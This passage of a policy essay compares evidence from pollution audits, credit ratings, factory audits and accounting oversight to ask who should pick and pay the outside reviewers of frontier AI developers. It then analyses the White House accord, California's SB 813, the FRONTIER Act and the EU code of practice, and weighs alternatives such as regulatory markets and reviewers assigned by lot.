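Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention.

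| Share of particle readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Judging by the particle readings, some auditors still skewed their reports.

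It is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms, because the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution where they had been assigned at random.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings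 were genuine.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The board's pattern of enforcement explains this quite well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant's reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. An honest audit hurt only the plants that the board was likely to punish. A more truthful reviewer might change much less at an AI company if nobody has the power or the will to act on the report.

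### Which parts of the package mattered

The Gujarat experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each part alone. The experiment therefore does not prove that choosing reviewers by lottery would fix AI review.

Weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. Checking may also work by itself, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their other clients.

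Duflo and colleagues think that the parts reinforced one another. In the invented example, the overseer needs far fewer spot checks when the company has no say in who comes back. Suppose the company still picks its reviewer, but an overseer checks one report in five and bars any reviewer it catches being lenient. The lenient reviewer's chance of returning falls from 0.9 to 0.72, so it still expects about 3.6 engagements, compared with the strict reviewer's 2. The overseer would have to check more than four reports in nine before the strict reviewer could expect more work. If reviewers are instead assigned without regard to their findings, and each returns with probability 0.7 unless barred, checking one report in five is enough, because the lenient reviewer then expects about 2.3 engagements and the strict one 3.3.

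Paying auditors from a pool would do little without the other changes. If a plant could still choose its auditor, it would keep choosing a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody checked could pocket the higher fee or give some of it to the plant.

The researchers also followed the system for only two years, and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat was convinced enough to extend random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any discretion over who audits whom. According to J-PAL, the plants pay a fixed cost for these audits. So a company can pay for a review without having power over the reviewer, as long as it can't change the fee or the reviewer. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, because it paid auditors from a central pool of research funds.

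### Who pays for bond ratings

Gujarat changed both who picked the auditor and who paid. The history of credit ratings is more informative about payment. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

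For four years, Moody's charged corporate bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so a change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. The difference disappeared once S&P charged them too.

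S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This small shift still cut the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P was merely correcting ratings that had been too harsh before 1974. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

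The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), however, concluded that ratings paid for by issuers give markets a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It pointed out that even among the mortgage-related securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, lower-rated ones defaulted more often over the following ten years.

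This is a fair defence of how the agencies ranked securities, but every grade can be too generous even when the ranking is correct. A good ranking may satisfy an investor choosing between two bonds, but a reviewer judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release has to get the grade itself right.

The bias doesn't necessarily go away when someone else pays. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against higher-rated bonds, so an investor who wants a risky bond benefits from an inflated rating. The right payer is one who loses money or reputation when the review is wrong. A government that wants fast releases would not qualify just because it isn't the developer.

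### Who pays for factory audits

Many large brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or lock fire exits. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-known standard for working conditions, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

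Brands nearly always decided who would pay for an audit, and interviewees said that the factory's record did not drive that decision. This weakens the most obvious objection, that better-run factories might be readier to pay. The researchers also compared audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between factories. But they had no back-checks, so they could see that auditors reported less but could not count the violations that auditors missed or left out. This makes the evidence weaker than Gujarat's.

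Auditors also recorded fewer violations if someone on the team had inspected the factory before, or if the team had less experience or training. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors keep checking what they checked last time and may grow too comfortable with the managers.

This is awkward for embedded evaluation, which depends on familiarity. METR's six people at Anthropic will presumably find more in their third month than in their first week, because a frontier developer is far harder to understand than a garment factory. But they may also come to see the company's problems the way its staff do. Replacing some of the team at intervals would help prevent that, though the team would lose some of its knowledge of the company.

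### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditors have faced the same incentive. Arthur Andersen stayed silent about fraud at Enron, a case Shlegeris's reader raised as a warning to AI assessors. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

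A reviewer's size doesn't guarantee its independence. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole would have done better to give up the client and protect its reputation. But Enron was the biggest client of the Houston office that did the audit, so the partners there had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. The Accenture staff whom Anthropic pays could likewise have more at stake than Accenture as a whole.

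Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its own membership has turned over with changes of administration. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

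Research suggests that inspection improved audits anyway. Some countries kept the board's inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) could compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

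Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings after a company's auditor came under the inspection regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Both studies rely on indirect signs of quality, because nobody can re-measure a company's true profits the way the colleges re-measured smoke. They still weaken the claim that a reviewer the company picks and pays must be useless. Inspection by someone who can end a reviewer's career seems to offset part of the incentive to please the company, but the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such inspector.

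### Reputation and trust

Defenders of company choice argue that reviewers who want to keep selling certificates have to be honest, because a certificate from a firm that approves everyone is worthless. There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found in related work that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate the market, but note that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes observers who complain that neither lost reputation nor regulatory penalties seem to deter rating agencies much.

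Reputation should restrain METR more than it restrained Andersen. METR's income comes from donors who want accurate reports about AI, and it would presumably lose their support if it became known for lenient reviews. But reputation only restrains a reviewer if people eventually find out who was wrong. People can see whether a bond defaults, but if a reviewer wrongly approves a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe follows and the approval looks correct.

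The other main argument for letting companies choose is that they may share more with a reviewer they trust. This is plausible because an AI reviewer needs a lot from the company, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could do much of their job by taking a sample at the boiler stack. Anthropic gave METR access that it would probably have refused a stranger, and OpenAI invited METR back twice during the Hugging Face investigation when the data had gaps. An assigned reviewer whom the company distrusted might get only what the rules required.

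*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal whose contributors include staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce. It accepts that access has to be secure enough to reassure the company, but argues that controlled terms can make it so. It notes that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and firms that test their security.

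There is no direct evidence that reviewers learn more when the company chooses them, and even if they do, they may report less of what they learn. A company may trust a reviewer for good reasons, such as keeping its secrets, or for bad ones, such as never embarrassing it, and its preference for one reviewer over another doesn't show which reason applies. A legal right to documents and interviews would make the company's trust less important, but it wouldn't make engineers volunteer information that nobody thought to ask for.

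### Where AI differs

Access can influence a reviewer the way a fee does, which complicates any attempt to copy Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues warn that reviewers who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put that access at risk. Paying METR from a central pool would change little if Anthropic could still decide whether METR gets access again. In the invented example, 0.9 and 0.5 would then be the probabilities of being invited back, and the reviewer's incentives would be the same.

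Reviewers of AI companies also have very few potential clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a specialist reviewer that offends one may lose a quarter of its possible work. Koivula and Tlaie add that many assessors are small and could easily come to rely on a single company. They and others have suggested pooled funding, but that would not increase the number of developers to review.

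Qualified reviewers are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. In Gujarat, by contrast, more certified auditors applied for the new system than it could take, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. The AI groups specialise, so a random draw could send SecureBio's biosecurity specialists to judge whether a model deceives its developers.

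Scarcity gives reviewers some bargaining power, since a developer that dismissed METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But a developer can go without a reviewer if nothing requires it to have one.

Measurement may be the hardest difference to overcome. Gujarat's back-checks and bonuses worked because two competent people using the same equipment at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. AI reviewers have no agreed measurement like that. OpenAI and Irregular got different results when they tested Astra's ability to attack hardened software, and their test conditions explain much of the difference. METR said that important evidence about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. If a second reviewer disagreed with METR's conclusion, an overseer could not infer that METR had been lenient, and so could not use the disagreement to set METR's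 bonus.

Brundage and colleagues take seriously the danger that reviewers paid by companies will rubber-stamp, but they found so little evidence on the alternatives that they recommend more research rather than any particular way of paying reviewers. With so little evidence, it makes sense to start with the parts of a review that someone else can repeat. An overseer could keep the exact version of a model that a reviewer tested and have a second team rerun some of the tests. It could also check whether a monitor was switched on during the weeks in question, or whether the reviewer had read the records cited in its report. These checks would catch a reviewer who invented or ignored facts, as many auditors in Gujarat did, but not one who had all the facts and interpreted them too generously.

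## What do the new laws and bills say about who may review?

No overseer has the power to repeat tests done by the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, or to bar those evaluators from the work. American lawmakers have begun to create overseers with these powers, mostly by having government license or designate private reviewers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The laws and bills differ on who picks the reviewer, who pays, who may qualify, who oversees the reviewers, and whether a company must accept a review.

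### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. Since the company decides what it intends, this is closer to a compliance review than an adequacy review, and a poorly designed control would pass if it worked as designed.

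The accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and companies need not publish the results, as the legal news site National Law Review pointed out. The government does not select or approve the auditors either. A company can therefore keep its promise by hiring METR, an accounting firm or a consultancy friendly to it.

The administration claimed no say over the choice, which is a little surprising. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, its officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ideological leanings. Under the accord, the officials have no formal way to keep those groups out.

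Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. He also promised to name an overseer and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Nobody seems to be responsible for inspecting auditors.

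On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting its controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls;
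- also by 31 January, each will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will check. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but it would be arguing with the client that had just hired it. Monitoring "model safety" also sounds broader than checking whether controls work as intended. The milestones CNA reported set no minimum for the auditor's access or independence, so each company can decide how broad the job is.

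The accord may matter most at companies that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had not already promised to admit outside evaluators. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Several states had begun to do so before the accord.

### California's designated reviewers

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Three Democrats sponsored the bill, but the Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6 and no senator voted against it, according to the voting record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

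The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to select and regulate IVOs, and gives it until 1 January 2028 to take the first required steps. An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the measurements and methods needed to assess them. The agency must also convene working groups to hear from interested parties on standards and procedures, then report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

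The official digest of SB 813's latest version lists duties for the agency and for IVOs but none for developers (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Review under the bill therefore appears to be voluntary, and a developer that wants a review would presumably choose an IVO and pay it.

Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. Under the first, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If someone then sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Because a certificate would have given this protection, a company choosing among several certifiers might well have looked for the most lenient one.

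Legislators dropped the presumption. They also gave the attorney general's role to a proposed commission on AI standards and safety, then replaced the commission with the existing agency. The final law is less likely to produce certificates of convenience, but it may produce few reviews. Developers might still hire an IVO to satisfy insurers, large customers or a later law that makes review compulsory.

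For a while the legislature tied SB 813 to a companion measure, AB 1405, on AI auditors in general. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state, which would have published their details and taken reports of misconduct. One version of SB 813 would have had the commission set the criteria for an AI auditor to qualify as an IVO, and the bill would have taken effect only if AB 1405 did too. The final digest of SB 813 contains neither provision.

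Enrolling auditors on a register tells customers who they are and makes it easier to remove a dishonest one. Designating an organisation means judging that it is good at the work, so whoever designates reviewers has more influence than whoever keeps a register over which reviewers a company can choose from.

Connecticut has planned a pilot for up to five IVOs. The cap gives still more influence to the state, which may have to turn away competent organisations. A bill in Congress would override Illinois's frontier safety measure, SB 315, along with parts of California's and New York's laws.

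### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed of the American texts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

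The bill applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires reviews of two groups of these companies.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Compliance audit | Every year | Every year |
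| Adequacy assessment | None | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Licence for the reviewer | Not required | Required for the adequacy assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests to fall into a tier. Affiliates count, so xAI's figures would include those of its owner, SpaceX. But a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would not qualify even as "large", and would need no audit, even if its own staff were using very dangerous models. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

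### The annual audit

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but it must be competent to do the audit and have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

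The sponsors did not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers free use of a company's models, such as the credits OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation.

The bill also bans the developer from making any payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but auditors still have most of their incentive to be lenient, because a developer could drop a strict auditor after one year. The bill neither requires developers to change auditors periodically nor protects an auditor from being replaced.

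The auditor would get timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer could impose security rules, such as limiting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the government an unredacted copy.

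The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. An auditor of OpenAI's decision on Astra could therefore have demanded to see the company's Critical security standard, but would have had no duty to judge whether it was any good.

### Licensed IVOs

An IVO would make that judgement. Each very large developer would have to retain an IVO to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally.

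The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, this official would have to issue rules on conflicts of interest, the disclosure of funding, and IVOs' checks on their own staff and leaders. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is much harder than showing that it has no stake in one client. The official would presumably have to decide in the rules how independent a nonprofit is if it takes free model access from several developers.

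An applicant would also submit a plan setting out:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use to judge a developer;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- which subcontractors it would use, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate. But two applicants could propose quite different plans and both be licensed. A developer choosing between them would also be choosing part of the standard it is reviewed against.

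The rules would also have to list reasons for revoking a licence, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence and outdated methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing, which works against its incentive to please the client.

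An IVO would have little to fear except revocation. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report but sets no fine for it, while developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking their own duties. An IVO would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would do the work, since one disaster could bankrupt any reviewer of this size. But financial auditors work knowing that investors may sue them, and IVOs would not face that pressure.

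The threat of revocation therefore has to be credible, which requires frequent checks when the company picks the reviewer. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, and the wording seems loose enough to let the Under Secretary send in a different IVO from the one whose work is in question. But the bill sets no minimum number of checks, so an Under Secretary with little money or interest could order none.

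Congress would get some independent information about this from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO would report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry, and how to protect that independence. These reports could embarrass a lax Under Secretary, but the GAO could not revoke an IVO's licence.

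The bill also leaves two odd gaps in its rules on paying the IVO. It bans results-based pay for the annual audit but not for the IVO, even though the IVO makes the harder and more consequential judgement. The Under Secretary could add such a ban through the conflict-of-interest rules. The bill also doesn't specify who pays the IVO. A developer that must "retain" one would normally pay it, though a reviewer such as METR might refuse the fee.

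The other gap is that the Under Secretary has a deadline for writing the rules but none for granting a licence. A very large developer does not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If no applicant ever succeeded, the compulsory assessment would never begin, even if nobody repealed the requirement.

### What an IVO could see and publish

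Once licensed and hired, an IVO would have much stronger rights than OpenAI's current assessors. The developer must give it timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. Security rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO must describe any important limits on its access.

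In the example of the broken monitor, Apollo might never have reached the engineer who knew about it. An IVO could ask for the engineer by name, and the company would risk a daily fine if it refused without good reason. But the IVO would still need to know that the engineer had relevant information. The bill does not protect employees who approach a reviewer themselves, which is a serious omission given the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals.

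The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion on whether the plan was enough. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model by emergency order.

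The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer would publish with a description of what it had removed and why. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect something on a fixed list, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. That is narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's October assessment, though "trade secrets" could cover a great deal. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general objected to a redaction, the Under Secretary could examine the full report and decide whether the redaction went too far. The public could not obtain the full report through a freedom of information request.

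### Overriding the states

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says it targets laws including New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

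There are good reasons for a single national system. Few people can do this work, and overlapping reports would use up their time if a developer had to satisfy a different reviewer in every large state. A federal licence would also spare IVOs from satisfying several licensing bodies with different ideas of independence.

But the override has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, while the first compliance audits would be due a year later. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed an IVO the next day, very large developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to retain one. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own requirements in these areas. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, very large developers would face only the annual compliance audit, and states could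 not impose an adequacy review of their own.

SB 813 might survive because it regulates the state agency and the IVOs and apparently places no duties on developers. California could then still designate IVOs but could not require any developer to hire one.

States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could ask to receive reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. States could therefore act when federal enforcement was weak, but they could not replace a weak federal licensing system.

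### The European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them but does not require outsiders to do it. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Developers can voluntarily sign the code as a way to show that they are meeting the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign in 2025, while Meta refused.

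Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and proper security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The company finds and appoints them, and no European body licenses them.

A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it has searched properly, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception makes sense because there are few reviewers, but it relies on the company's own view of who is qualified, so a company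 that set its requirements high enough could truthfully report that nobody had met them.

Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. This lets outsiders check the earlier work, but only once the public has the model.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model when the company's information is insufficient or when there are signs of a serious risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. In that case the government picks the reviewer. The Commission would use this power for particular investigations, so companies would still arrange their own routine evaluations.

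### Eligibility and choice

| Instrument | Who picks the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who may qualify? | Who oversees reviewers? | Is review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company, presumably | Anyone independent, with no definition | Nobody | No |
| California SB 813 | Company, presumably | Company, presumably | Organisations the state designates for their expertise | Government Operations Agency | Apparently not |
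| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Company | Company, but not according to results | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the client | No licensing body | Yes, for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Company, from licensed IVOs | Company, presumably | Organisations independent of the AI industry, with an adequate plan | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for very large developers, once an IVO is available |
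| EU code of practice | Company | Not specified | Independent experts with proper security | No licensing body | For signatories, with exceptions |

Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act's upper tier, the government decides who is eligible to review and the company chooses from that group. The accord and the EU code leave eligibility largely to the company as well. None of the texts provides for routine review by someone the company did not select.

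Licensing helps only to a limited extent, because a company that wants an easy review can still hire the most lenient IVO that keeps its licence. Suppose five IVOs hold licences and, given the same evidence, would report two, four, six, eight and ten serious deficiencies at the company. The company will hire the first or, if the Under Secretary revokes that licence, the second. Licensing three additional strict IVOs would not change its choice, but licensing an even more lenient one would. If somebody instead assigned one of the five at random, the report would list six deficiencies on average.

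A compulsory system has to work even for a company that wants to avoid scrutiny, and that company will look first at the least strict reviewers on the list. Not every company wants a lenient reviewer, and Anthropic's choice of METR suggests that it didn't.

This also complicates the GAO's task under the FRONTIER Act, which would require it to examine both the barriers to a "competitive and robust" market for IVOs and the IVOs' independence. More IVOs would ease the shortage of reviewers and make it easier to replace a bad one. But as long as companies choose their own reviewers, more competition would also give them more chances to find a lenient one.

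The overseer could instead keep the list short and strict. Then it would matter a great deal who gets on it, and an official who answers to whichever administration is in power would decide.

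## How could a reviewer be chosen by neither the company nor a party?

A company that picks its reviewer from a government list can choose the most lenient name on it, and an official who controls the list can fill it with political allies. There are five main ways to keep either from controlling the choice: let licensed reviewers compete under strict supervision, draw a reviewer by lot, let an insurer choose, divide the nominations among rivals, or have each side strike names from a list.

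### Competing licensed reviewers

The IVOs in recent American laws and bills descend from an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first circulated in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that government decide what results it wants and license private regulators, either firms or nonprofits, that can deliver them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulator would set requirements for its clients and could fine them. Government would check the results and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

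One example is the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. The government would appoint a group of experts to license testing companies, and ask the group to judge whether a testing company's methods justify high confidence that the model resists the strongest known attacks. Testing companies could invent their own methods, and the experts would demand more of them as attacks improved.

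Hadfield and Clark intend this design to solve two problems. Officials can't write technical rules as fast as AI changes, and if companies or industry committees write the rules instead, they also make choices about values that elected governments should make. The design does less to limit the company's influence over its reviewer, because the company still chooses the reviewer. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, since every licensed regulator must meet the government's targets.

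That reply works when government can measure the results, such as the number of accidents self-driving cars have under each regulator. But nobody can count the catastrophes that a reviewer of frontier models has prevented, so a lenient reviewer could keep its clients and its licence for years.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in AI Frontiers that government would need experts who could second-guess the reviewers, and that if it had them, it would have much less reason to use private reviewers at all. Hadfield and Clark argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies, and that competitors would expose each other's cheating. This is persuasive for AI in banking or hiring, but only about half a dozen companies train frontier models, so supervising five or ten regulators instead would save the government little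 work.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market. They also warn that governments may not pay for proper oversight, and cite the underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that a government has enough power to make every developer use a regulator.

Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the design and has written model legislation for it. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that review should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary review more naturally. The market is therefore least suitable for the decisions that matter most at frontier developers.

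A market could still enlarge the pool of reviewers. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) expect the FRONTIER Act to attract engineers, security researchers and auditors, and argue that groups such as METR and Apollo already have much of the expertise. Steady demand for reviews would probably help the pool grow, no matter who assigned the reviewers.

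### Assignment by lot, paid from a levy

In a lottery, the overseer licenses a pool of reviewers, collects a levy from all developers and draws a reviewer for each. A company can object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this design, although it tested random assignment together with other changes.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie do not mention a lottery, but a fund like this could easily hold one. According to Fathom, a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 also calls for pooled funding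 and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund. That would be quick, but a company could stop paying after a harsh review. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though legislators could cut the rate to weaken the reviewers.

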